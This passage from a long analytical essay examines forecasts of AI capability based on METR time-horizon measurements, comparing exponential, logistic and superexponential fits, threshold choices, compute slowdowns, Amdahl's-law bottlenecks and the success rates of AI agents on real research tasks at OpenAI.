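The most likely reason is that the inputs to AI have also grown exponentially. Suppose the horizon h is proportional to C^a, where C is computing power and a is a constant. If computing power grows as e^(gt), the horizon grows as e^(agt). The steady trend in the horizon would then depend on steady growth in computing power, just as Moore's law can follow from Wright's law when production grows exponentially.

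*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that the horizon depends on the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and that finding better algorithms depends on the computing power available for experiments. Under these assumptions, when computing power for training and experiments grows at the same rate, the growth rate of the horizon is proportional to that rate. For example, the horizon would grow half as fast if the growth rate of computing power halved.

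Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members use essentially the same algorithms but different amounts of computing power. On logarithmic scales, the plot of horizon against computing power was close to a straight line, with similar slopes for both families. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within the families. But most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks, and the line levelled off slightly at the top. The researchers don't consider the result decisive.

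The effect of computing power also depends on whether the errors being reduced are in predicting text or in completing tasks. Ord said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that halving the remaining error in AI scaling laws takes a million times as much computing power, but those laws mainly describe how well a model predicts text. If halving the errors on a task took that much more computing power, the horizon could not have doubled every few months. Hilton argues that doubling the horizon should instead take about twice as much training, because a system that works on tasks twice as long gets feedback half as often. The growth rates that Whitfill and colleagues report for computing power and algorithms imply a figure closer to four times as much. With either figure, the horizon would grow exponentially as long as the inputs did.

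It is hard to tell which inputs matter most, because they have all grown together. Sourbut guesses that the main one is data, meaning relevant examples and practice. If he is right, the trend in software may not extend to work where such data is slow or expensive to collect.

### What happens if the inputs grow more slowly

Companies can't increase spending on computing power at the present rate forever. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections, in which its computing power grows at roughly the historical rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. In their forecast, the 50% horizon reaches one month in 2033 instead of 2029, and the 80% horizon reaches one month seven years later than it would if the trend continued.

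Those dates start from the seven-month doubling time and are probably too late. On METR's figures from November 2026, a month-long horizon is about two doublings away, so AI could reach it before the projected slowdown begins. A slowdown would have a larger effect on more distant thresholds. Suppose the horizon doubles every four months for two more years and every eight months after that. A threshold six doublings away isn't delayed, one eight doublings away is delayed by eight months, and one 12 doublings away is delayed by two years.

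The slowdown could also come sooner. Hilton attributed the faster growth since 2024 to reinforcement learning, in which AI models practise tasks and learn from the results. Companies had used little computing power for it before, so they could increase the amount very quickly, but only until it became a large part of their total costs. Sourbut estimated in May 2026 that computing power for this kind of practice was growing perhaps tenfold a year. He expected growth to fall to about fourfold and eventually to about 1.5-fold, the rate at which hardware improves. If the horizon's growth rate fell in proportion, a doubling time of four months would become:

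| Yearly growth in computing power | Doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 4 months |
| 4 times | 6.6 months |
| 1.5 times | 23 months |

METR's November figures show no such slowdown yet. The calculation also assumes that better algorithms require more computing power for experiments. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption excludes the case where AI systems do enough of the research to speed up progress without more computing power.

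## How much does the date depend on the curve and the threshold?

The best argument for forecasting from an exponential trend is that even a large error in estimating the remaining work changes the date only a little. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI needs a time horizon of 100 hours to do some job, when it needs 800. If the horizon keeps doubling every 110 days, AI will reach 800 hours three doublings, or 11 months, after it reaches 100. If the horizon grew by a fixed number of hours each year, the wait could be roughly eight times as long as forecast.

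People who disagree widely about what AI must be able to do can therefore still forecast similar dates if growth stays exponential and they agree on the doubling time. The table starts from a horizon of 16 hours, the most that METR could reliably measure before its November update. The doubling times of 89 days for models since 2024 and 131 days for models since 2023 are METR's January figures. The 110-day doubling time is close to the figure that press accounts gave in November, and 207 days is close to the original seven months.

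| Doubling time | Time to one working month (167 hours) | Time to one working year (2,000 hours) | Extra time for 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 301 days | 620 days | 207 days |
| 110 days | 372 days | 766 days | 255 days |
| 131 days | 443 days | 913 days | 304 days |
| 207 days | 700 days | 1,442 days | 481 days |

Going from 16 hours to a working month takes 3.4 doublings, and going to a working year takes 7.0. The last column adds 2.3 doublings because Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons. The shortest forecast in the table is ten months, and the longest, for a working year at 80% success, is more than five years. Recent models can reportedly manage a working week, and starting from there instead of 16 hours would bring every date forward by 1.3 doublings, or about five months if each doubling takes 110 days.

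Researchers disagree about how much requiring 80% success shortens a model's time horizon. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates this from a model in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. The hard tasks pull the average success rate down more than the easy ones push it up, so the 80% horizon of the best model in the data was five or six minutes, compared with METR's 42. METR staff replied that their curve already reflects this variation, because they fit it to all the tasks of each length. A statistician who works with METR got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. He suspected that the paper's estimate was too low because it treated errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. The highest and lowest of these estimates are about four doublings apart, which is 15 months at 110 days per doubling.

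### Why early data can't reveal a ceiling

All the dates in the table assume that growth stays exponential until the horizon reaches the threshold. Suppose instead that the horizon h follows a logistic curve,

h = K/(1 + e^(−k(t − m))),

where K is the ceiling and m is the date when the horizon reaches half of it. Long before m, this curve is almost identical to the exponential K × e^(k(t − m)). Dividing one by the other gives

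logistic/exponential = 1 − h/K.

A logistic curve is therefore 1% below the matching exponential at 1% of its ceiling, and only 10% below it at 10%. The next table uses a ceiling of 160 hours, just under a working month, and a current horizon of 16 hours.

| Doublings of the exponential from now | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4.4 hours | 4.3 hours |
| 0 | 18 hours | 16 hours |
| 1 | 36 hours | 29 hours |
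| 2 | 71 hours | 49 hours |
| 3 | 142 hours | 75 hours |
| 4 | 284 hours | 102 hours |
| 6 | 1,138 hours | 140 hours |

The exponential curve passes a working month after a little over three more doublings, but the logistic curve never reaches it. The two curves differ today by less than two hours, and METR's error range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours. With that much error, the test might not show which curve fits better even after three more doublings.

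METR gives two reasons for not fitting a logistic curve to its data. The first is that it has seen no sign of growth slowing down, but this is weak evidence because a logistic curve far below its ceiling shows no sign of slowing either. The second, stronger reason is that when all the data come from the early part of the curve, small changes in them can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

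### A forecast that growth was about to level off

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They used METR's original estimates for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). They first fitted a single logistic curve and found that its inflection point, after which each month's gain is smaller than the last, was 6 June 2025. Kwa and colleagues had also tried a logistic curve, but put the inflection point far in the future.

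A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The best models of mid-2025 had horizons of one and a half to two hours, so this curve levels off at only three to four hours.

Their second model treats reasoning as a separate advance. OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, was the first of the models explicitly trained to reason at length before answering. Ge and colleagues write the horizon as

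h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning),

where "base" is what a model can do without this training, "reasoning" is zero for models that lack it, and the two γs are constants. Base and reasoning each follow their own logistic curve. Fitted to METR's data, the base curve has its inflection point in November 2024 and the reasoning curve in June 2026.

Multiplying the two makes a series of temporary advances look like one steady exponential. Suppose there are k advances, each of which grows at the same rate and then levels off. At first the product grows k times as fast as any one of them. After j have levelled off, only k − j still contribute, so growth gradually slows and stops when the last one levels off. Ge and colleagues prove a version of this for advances that arrive at regular intervals. On their account, anyone who extends METR's line assumes that an advance as important as reasoning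 will arrive each time the previous one levels off.

The two-part model's forecast was almost the same as METR's until about July 2026 and then levelled off. Ge and colleagues also tried other curves for the two parts. Taking the square roots of their reported errors, which appear to be in minutes, gives a typical error for each fit:

| Curve | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Single logistic | 5 minutes |
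| Two-part, logistic | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 18 minutes |
| Two-part, flexible (splines) | 23 minutes |
| Two-part, exponential | 54 minutes |

These figures favour the logistic curves more than they should. They measure error in minutes, so a 10% error on a model with a three-hour horizon counts for more than a tenfold error on a model with a one-minute horizon. METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons, where the tenfold error counts for far more, so the line wasn't fitted to minimise error in minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. They also note that their models have more adjustable numbers than METR's, that they checked them only against the data used to fit them, and that nobody has validated the assumption that the parts multiply. They wanted to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, and they consider continued exponential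 growth plausible too.

The single logistic curve was already out of date when the paper appeared on 9 February 2026. Seven weeks earlier, METR had published an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on the original tasks, which is above the curve's ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6 followed later in February with a horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the lower end of the margin of error for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 hours, which is also above the ceiling.

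The two-part model took longer to fail. It agreed with METR's seven-month doubling trend until July 2026, when extending that trend from GPT-5 gives a horizon of about seven hours. By then both of the model's parts were at least half of their ceilings, so their product was at least a quarter of its ceiling. The plateau could therefore be no higher than about 28 hours, but recent AI models can reportedly complete tasks of about 40 hours.

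A higher ceiling remains possible, and so does Ge and colleagues' explanation for the trend. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January figures, forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies can no longer expand reinforcement learning so quickly. Growth would then still be exponential, but at a slower rate and without a ceiling.

### Could growth be faster than exponential?

Other forecasters think the exponential is too slow. If the first doubling takes time D and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, n doublings take

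D × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1.

As n increases, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 10D, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten times the length of the first doubling. The table again starts from 16 hours and uses a first doubling of 110 days.

| Threshold | Doublings | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 3.4 | 372 days | 330 days |
| One working year | 7.0 | 766 days | 572 days |
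| 125 working years | 13.9 | 1,532 days | 847 days |
| Any length at all | Infinite | Never | 1,100 days |

The choice of curve changes the forecast date by six weeks for the nearest threshold and by almost two years for the 125-year threshold.

The AI Futures Project expects such growth mainly for a conceptual reason. People can carry out tasks of almost any length because they have general skills, or "meta-skills", such as planning, investigating subtle problems and correcting their own errors. A ten-hour programming task often needs more of these skills than a one-hour task. But someone who can make steady progress for ten days needs few new skills to continue for a hundred, and almost none to go from a million years to ten million. If AI systems learn skills at a constant rate, each doubling of the task length they can handle should therefore take less time than the last.

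METR partly agrees, saying there is a good argument that AGI would have an infinite time horizon, so growth must eventually become superexponential. But it warns that the AI Futures model is highly sensitive to how superexponential the growth is, and that there is little data on this. The AI Futures Project notes, however, that METR scores AI by its absolute success rate, so a system better than any person could still fail at most extremely long tasks and thus have a finite horizon.

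Hilton, whose hardest-subtask model appeared in the previous section, thinks a superexponential fit to METR's measurements should get no more than about 5% weight unless AI is speeding up its own development. He argues that the reasoning about meta-skills would also predict accelerating chess ratings, since a chess program might need fewer new skills to go from 3400 to 3500 than from 2400 to 2500. In his model, the logarithm of the horizon behaves like a chess rating, so a steadily rising rating corresponds to an exponentially growing horizon.

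A forecaster from the AI Futures Project replied that a rating of 3400 is already far beyond the best human players. He thought AI that could do million-year tasks would be roughly as good as top humans, and that extending this to ten million years would be like gaining a tiny fraction of a rating point, while going from one hour to ten would be more like gaining 100 points. He agreed with Hilton that the existing data hardly distinguish the two kinds of growth. His team had originally given them equal weight, and he was considering giving more weight to superexponential growth.

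The reply makes it plausible that growth accelerates at some task length between an hour and a million years, but the date depends on the length at which acceleration starts. If new skills still matter a great deal between week-long and year-long tasks, growth could stay exponential until AI has passed the thresholds most forecasters care about.

### What the data say about acceleration

Kwa and colleagues compared three curves on models released between 2019 and March 2025. METR reports that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. In the simplest hyperbola, A/(T − t), each doubling takes half as long as the last. If they fitted that form, its poor fit is little evidence against slower superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes only 10% less time than the last.

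Growth has been faster since 2024, which either steady acceleration or a one-off increase in pace could explain. Epoch AI finds a clear acceleration in several measures of AI capability that seems to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, though it says harder-to-check work may not have sped up as much. A forecaster should extend the new rate if they believe the change was a one-off, but expect the rate to keep rising if they believe growth is steadily accelerating.

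The horizon grew from about six minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to about 40 hours by November 2026, or 8.6 doublings in 30 months. A constant doubling time of 3.5 months would produce that growth. So would a first doubling of five months with each later one 10% shorter, but on that curve the next doubling would take only two months. o1 and Claude Opus 4.6, released between those dates, both came earlier than either curve implies but were closer to the constant one. This is evidence against steady acceleration since 2024, but only mild evidence, because METR changed its tasks during the period.

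*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* makes a fuller comparison, using METR's revised data up to GPT-5.2. Four curves fitted almost equally well and gave these average dates for the 50% horizon:

| Curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law, which came out superexponential | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic, also superexponential | November 2027 | December 2029 |
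| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

Newer models have made the dates obsolete. But the dates from the three curves that keep rising spanned ten months at the nearer threshold and 31 months at the further one, entirely because of the choice of curve. The reanalysis also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date, and the data didn't change the initial guess about that date.

Computers have a much longer record than the seven years METR's covers. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) studied six measures of data storage, bandwidth and computing speed, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. They could statistically reject a simple exponential for all six because doubling times had become shorter. In the curve they fitted, as in the 10% example, each doubling is shorter than the last by a fixed percentage.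 Two exponentials joined at a break fitted about equally well, and the curves that agreed on the past "diverge wildly" when extended. Superexponential growth in technology therefore has precedent, but even more than a century of data wasn't enough to identify its form. The fitted superexponential curves also reach infinity at a finite date, which is physically impossible, so the growth they describe must break down before then.

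AI 2027's superexponential forecast did badly in its first year. Its line reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, as a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (2025) pointed out. *tdko's Shortform* itself noted that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes in August. Claude Opus 4.5 reached only 27 minutes in November, about three doublings short of the forecast. A gentler superexponential curve would have missed by less, so the result counts more against AI 2027's curve than against superexponential growth in general.

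None of this covers acceleration caused by AI itself, which Hilton sets aside. METR found that help from AI had sped up progress at Anthropic, and such help could shorten doubling times whether or not meta-skills do.

### How forecasters choose the threshold

Most thresholds come from an argument about what a worker does. The one-month threshold rests partly on how long a new employee takes to become useful. Someone who thinks research depends on longer projects might choose one year or three years instead, which would require 3.6 or 5.2 more doublings than a month. The reanalysis includes 125 years as a possible threshold for the automated programmer in the AI Futures Project's forecasts. Going from a month to 125 years takes 10.5 doublings, which would last more than three years at 110 days per doubling and about six years at 207.

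It isn't clear what such thresholds mean. METR asks whether an AI system with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project with the feedback a manager normally gives, or could do the whole job independently. None of METR's tasks involved going back and forth with a person, so we can't tell from its data. Its tasks are also self-contained, while most projects that take people months require them to work together.

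A threshold can also be based on human performance. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task on which AI is more reliable than METR's human testers. On that definition, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the ordinary 50% horizon over the same period. The post estimates, with substantial uncertainty, that AI would match people on tasks of all lengths in roughly 2026 or 2027.

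The shapes of the success curves can explain most of this difference. In the previous section, b was the steepness with which success falls as tasks get longer, and METR's testers had a b of 0.56. Write c for their steepness and b for the AI system's. Setting the two success rates equal shows that each doubling of the system's 50% horizon adds

b/(b − c)

doublings to the length at which the curves cross. If b is 0.78, the multiplier is 3.5, close to the ratio of 6.8 months to 1.9. If b is 0.58, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, it is 29. When b falls to 0.56 the curves no longer cross, and a system with a longer 50% horizon than the testers is ahead of them at every length.

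Under this definition, the horizon can become infinite while the ordinary horizon is still growing exponentially, so whether growth is superexponential depends partly on how the forecaster defines success. But dividing by such a small difference makes the result extremely sensitive to errors in either curve. The weaknesses of METR's human data also affect the comparison.

Several reasonable choices about the threshold can together move the forecast date by years. One forecaster might require a month-long horizon at 50% success, which is 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. Another might require year-long projects (3.6 more doublings) and 80% success (2.3 more), and might also assume that real work is as hard for AI as test tasks ten times as long (3.3 more). At 110 days per doubling, the first forecaster's date is one year away and the second's is 3.8 years away. At 207 days per doubling, the dates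 are 1.9 and 7.1 years away.

Adding a fixed number of doublings to allow for the gap between tests and real work assumes that the gap stays the same size. Naam argues that it is growing, because the length of real tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If he is right, no fixed number of extra doublings can allow for the gap.

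## Does completing the measured subtasks deliver the technology?

A forecaster can be right about the trend and the threshold and still get the date wrong, because completing the measured subtasks may not produce the technology. People raised this objection to claims about AI decades before there was a trend to extrapolate.

### Are early successes on the way to the goal?

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who worked on machine translation in the 1950s, used the term "first-step fallacy" for the belief that every improvement in AI programs, however small, is a step along a continuous path to machine intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI from the 1960s onwards, took up the idea and in 2012 repeated a comparison by his brother Stuart, who thought such claims were like saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon. Each branch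 brings the monkey closer, so a chart of its height would show steady progress even though no tree is tall enough to reach the Moon.

The later history of machine translation gives some support to both sides. In 1960 Bar-Hillel argued that no program could work out what "pen" means in "the box was in the pen", because it would have to know that a box fits inside a child's playpen but not inside a writing pen. Language models now handle sentences like this easily, but they learned to do so from huge amounts of text, not by extending the dictionaries and grammar rules of the 1950s. Extrapolating the progress of those early programs would have given no sound basis for a date, even though the goal turned out to be reachable.

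The fallacy shows that a forecaster needs some account of how the steps lead to the goal, not that the goal is out of reach. Genome sequencing had such an account, because the finished genome consisted of the letters that researchers were counting. The time-horizon models discussed earlier give a partial account for AI. If errors become rarer, systems can complete longer tasks made of the same kinds of subtask, but that gives no reason to expect success at kinds of subtask where systems always fail.

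A system can also reach human-level performance on a test long before it is useful. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that language models had beaten people on a reading comprehension benchmark by 2018, but they were still useless for most tasks.

Karnofsky similarly argued in 2021 that AI need not acquire abilities in the order people do. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, yet telling photographs of dogs and cats apart was still the subject of a programming competition in 2013. If AI instead matched the abilities of insects, then mice, then monkeys, it might show few signs of scientific ability until just before acquiring it. He also doubted that anyone could chart AI's overall capability on a vertical axis that experts would accept.

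One possible order he listed was that AI would do anything a person can do in one second, then in ten seconds, and so on. He thought this progression would be confusing to forecast from. METR's time horizon, published four years later, measures roughly this, so forecasters can now track the progression numerically. Experts still disagree about what it means. The AI Futures Project considers METR's tasks the best available basis for extrapolation, while Transformer's critique argues that they provide almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers.

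Karnofsky preferred to extrapolate underlying factors, such as the size and cost of AI models. He compared this to watching water heat from 70°F to 150°F and expecting it to bubble at 212°F, although nothing is bubbling yet. People know water's boiling point because they have boiled it before. Nobody has yet seen transformative AI arrive, so a forecaster who tracks computing power doesn't know the threshold from experience any more than one who tracks tasks does.

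### Bottlenecks and Amdahl's law

Even if AI can do most of a job, the rest may hold it up. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the basic argument in 1967 about computers with many processors, which can speed up only the parts of a program that don't have to run one after another. If a share a of the work becomes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then

overall speed-up = 1/((1 − a) + a/s).

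As s grows without limit, a/s disappears and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − a).

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI ten times faster | AI instantaneous |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

If a research project takes 100 days and AI can do 90 days' worth of it instantly, the project still takes ten days. Automating nine of those ten days makes it ten times faster again, although the share automated rises only from 90% to 99%. The last few percentage points therefore speed up the project far more than the first few, which a chart of the share automated doesn't show.

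The logistic curve fitted earlier to Anthropic's R&D Automation Index shows how large the effect could be. With a ceiling of 100%, the share of research that Claude leads would rise from 26% in August 2026 to 92% in February 2027, and the limit on the speed-up would rise from 1.35 to about 13. With a ceiling of 50%, the limit would never exceed two. (These are upper limits, and they treat the index as a share of working time. Work that Claude leads still takes time, and people still supervise it.)

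The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) similarly predicts that, as automation progresses inside the company, the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. Computing power for experiments is another limit, and AI that writes code faster doesn't increase it.

Amdahl's law assumes that the job keeps the same parts in the same proportions, but people can reorganise work. Coey argues in *On Jaggedness* that today's jobs reflect what made economic sense before AI, and that companies may have strong incentives to make jobs less messy and easier to divide. He uses the O-ring model from economics, in which a product works only if every task behind it succeeds. Suppose a job has ten tasks, and AI succeeds at nine of them 95% of the time and at the last one 20% of the time. Its average success rate is 87.5%, but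 it completes the whole job only 13% of the time. If the company gives the weak task to a person or redesigns the job to remove it, AI completes all nine remaining tasks 63% of the time.

Self-driving taxis reached customers in much this way, because companies chose cities and streets that suited the cars. This kind of reorganisation can produce a valuable technology well before AI can do the original job. But that technology is different from the one forecast, so a forecast of "AI that can do all research work" by that date would still be wrong.

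Some evidence suggests that bottlenecks at AI companies are easing. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers fix problems with their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents (AI systems that carry out tasks using tools) took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding them. METR's study of Anthropic found no bottleneck that would prevent research from accelerating further, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how thoroughly METR was able to investigate them.

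### Which subtasks are missing from the list?

People usually test AI on work that is easy to score. Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward*, from late 2024, gives the example of testing whether AI can pass the bar exam instead of whether it can practise law. It also lists jobs that nobody thinks to test because AI can't yet attempt them, including managing a room of eight-year-olds, troubleshooting an underperforming team and writing a tightly plotted novel.

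It compares this to a robot that wins Olympic gold medals in skiing, gymnastics, swimming and climbing. The robot has never tried a sport with an opponent or a teammate, but anyone who overlooked this might think it was about to win everything. Its medal count would rise quickly and then stop, and the early results would give no sign of the coming stop.

A reader replied that several of these examples depend more on access than on ability. AI can't troubleshoot a team whose messages it can't read, but a company could give it the messages. That is true of some of them, and it suggests that forecasters should separate tasks that AI fails from tasks that nobody has let it try, because granting permission might take a week, while nobody knows how long a missing ability would take to develop.

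Lee points out that in office work it is sometimes unclear which task needs doing, goals change during a project, and people may disagree about whether the result is any good. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that METR's chart covers only software and requires only a 50% success rate. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he doubts that a model with a 16-hour horizon could watch a new two-hour film and sensibly discuss the main points of its plot.

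METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If the horizon for some necessary kind of work were a thousand times shorter than for software, AI would reach any given task length in that work about ten doublings later. If both horizons doubled every 110 days, the delay would be about three years. It would be longer if the horizon for that work grew more slowly, which it might.

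Companies train AI with the same kind of scoring that researchers use to test it. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning works well in coding and mathematics because a program can check the answer. It is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a new research direction. Tests made of checkable tasks therefore sample the work where training is most effective. This could bias the measured growth rate as well as the measured level.

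### What happens on tasks that need judgement?

In their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues at METR included tasks that need more judgement than those in the earlier time-horizon tests. In one, AI models had to design new tests of AI. METR's researchers scored the designs and didn't consider any of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

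However, the models are improving at designing tests. METR rated recent ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Two verbal grades aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, or even to tell whether the next step, from borderline to clearly useful, is smaller or larger than the last one. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

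METR has also tested AI agents on research that is open-ended but easy to score. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR measured the agents' "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Agents achieve more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, though this figure is very uncertain, and that the expenditure horizons of six AI models ranged from $0 to $3,300.

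In the speedrun, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. So scoring isn't the only difficulty. Timing a run shows whether an idea works, but most of the human effort still went into ideas that failed, and AI agents fell behind people as the budget grew.

### How often does AI succeed at real research tasks?

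A more direct check is to look at the tasks people actually give to AI at work. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed its researchers' tasks on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates varied widely around the average, depending on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments used to train and test models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half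 of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports rates for broader categories: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure.

OpenAI's researchers still supply most of the ideas. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), staff credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers working on the first stage of training said they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and one credited Codex with key insights. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named.

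Agents with a low success rate can still be useful. An agent that fails half the time can save a lot of work if someone can quickly identify the failures. When OpenAI asked staff what they would give up to keep the best agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power.

### Is real work improving more slowly than the tests?

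OpenAI's figures allow a rough comparison with METR's trend. For a task of length t, rearranging the constant hazard formula gives the length h at which agents succeed half the time:

h = t/log₂(1/success).

If we treat the 2–4 hour tasks as three hours long, the 23% success rate in March gives a half-success length, h, of 3/2.12, or 1.4 hours. The 46% rate in October gives 3/1.12, or 2.7 hours. So h grew 1.9 times in seven months, doubling about every 7.6 months. That is less than half the growth rate implied by METR's reported doubling time of about 3.6 months.

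The assumed length of three hours affects the level of h but not its growth, because t cancels when we divide October's h by March's. The choice of success curve matters much more. The next table repeats the calculation with the hardest-subtask model, in which h = t × success/(1 − success), and with METR's kind of curve, which passes through both success rates in each month because its steepness can vary.

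| Curve | Tasks used | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 2–4 hours | 1.4 hours | 2.7 hours | 7.6 months |
| Constant hazard | 4–8 hours | 2.0 hours | 4.0 hours | 7.3 months |
| Hardest subtask | 2–4 hours | 0.9 hours | 2.6 hours | 4.6 months |
| Hardest subtask | 4–8 hours | 0.9 hours | 3.2 hours | 3.8 months |
| METR's kind of curve | Both | 0.9 hours | 2.4 hours | 5.0 months |

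Performance on real research tasks improves half as fast as on the benchmark under the constant-hazard model, and almost as fast under the hardest-subtask model. Either model should give the same half-success length (the task length at which half of attempts succeed) for both groups of tasks. The constant-hazard model fits worse because it gives different lengths in both March and October, while the hardest-subtask model gives the same length in March but not in October. With only two success rates a month, this is weak evidence, but it doesn't favour the slower estimate.

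Changes in what researchers delegate could also distort the trend, and OpenAI warns that they may account for part of the improvement. Suppose half of all requests were for monitoring, with a 79% success rate, and half were for code to run finished models, with a 25% success rate. The overall rate would be 52%. If researchers came to trust the agents with more of the difficult code, and it rose to 70% of requests, the overall rate would fall to 41% without any change in the agents' ability. Researchers might instead learn what agents do well and delegate more of that, which would make progress look faster than it was.

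In the September edition of OpenAI's measurements, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and the charts excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. So even data from real work can leave out the tasks that are hardest to score. Over a six-month period, people also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks. The November figures are more useful for studying full automation because they count only work that agents finished on their own.

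### Naam's critique

The writer Ramez Naam thinks data of this kind discredit the benchmark forecasts. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he estimates that AI reaches 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, which published similar data with its Gemini 4 Argon model. He estimates that these tasks are 33 and 41 times shorter than benchmarks imply, and argues that the gap is widening.

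The figure of 16 minutes is higher than the raw data imply. Naam raised it to allow for requests that were ambiguous or impossible and for errors in the tools that the agents used, and he says that uncertainty about these adjustments doesn't change his overall conclusions much. We can check roughly how much they matter by drawing METR's kind of curve through OpenAI's two October success rates, then assuming that some share of the tasks was impossible for anyone:

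| Share of tasks that were impossible | 80% horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 17 minutes |
| 10% | 28 minutes |
| 20% | 46 minutes |

These values come from extending the curve well below the two-hour tasks at its lower end, so they only roughly indicate how sensitive the estimate is. A horizon of 46 minutes would reduce the gap at OpenAI from a factor of 33 to about 11. Naam would still be right that real tasks are much harder for AI, but the multiple depends heavily on something difficult to measure.

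The benchmark side of Naam's comparison is uncertain too. He estimates the newest models' time horizons from their scores on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, not from runs on METR's tasks. To convert the scores, he uses a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. METR's own 80% horizons are also disputed, and according to the reanalysis discussed earlier, they are about ten times too long. If that reanalysis is right, most of Naam's gap comes from an error in the benchmark's 80% figures rather than a difference between tests and real work.

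The gap is smaller at 50% success. Recent models can reportedly complete test tasks of about 40 hours half the time. That length is 10 to 17 times the October half-success lengths calculated above, which are between 2.4 and 4.0 hours. Much of this gap could exist because specialists who already know the work are faster than METR's testers, perhaps by as much as ten times. Kwa and colleagues warned in 2025 that horizons can differ by a large factor depending on the kind of task and on whose completion times are used as the standard.

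Naam's claim that the gap is growing matters more for forecasts. It depends on OpenAI's data alone, because Google has published figures for only one period, and on his choice of 80% success. Fitting the kind of curve METR uses to OpenAI's four success rates from March and October gives an 80% horizon that rose only from 13 to 17 minutes, which implies a doubling time of about 19 months. On the same curve, the 50% horizon rose from 54 minutes to 2.4 hours, which implies a doubling time of about five months.

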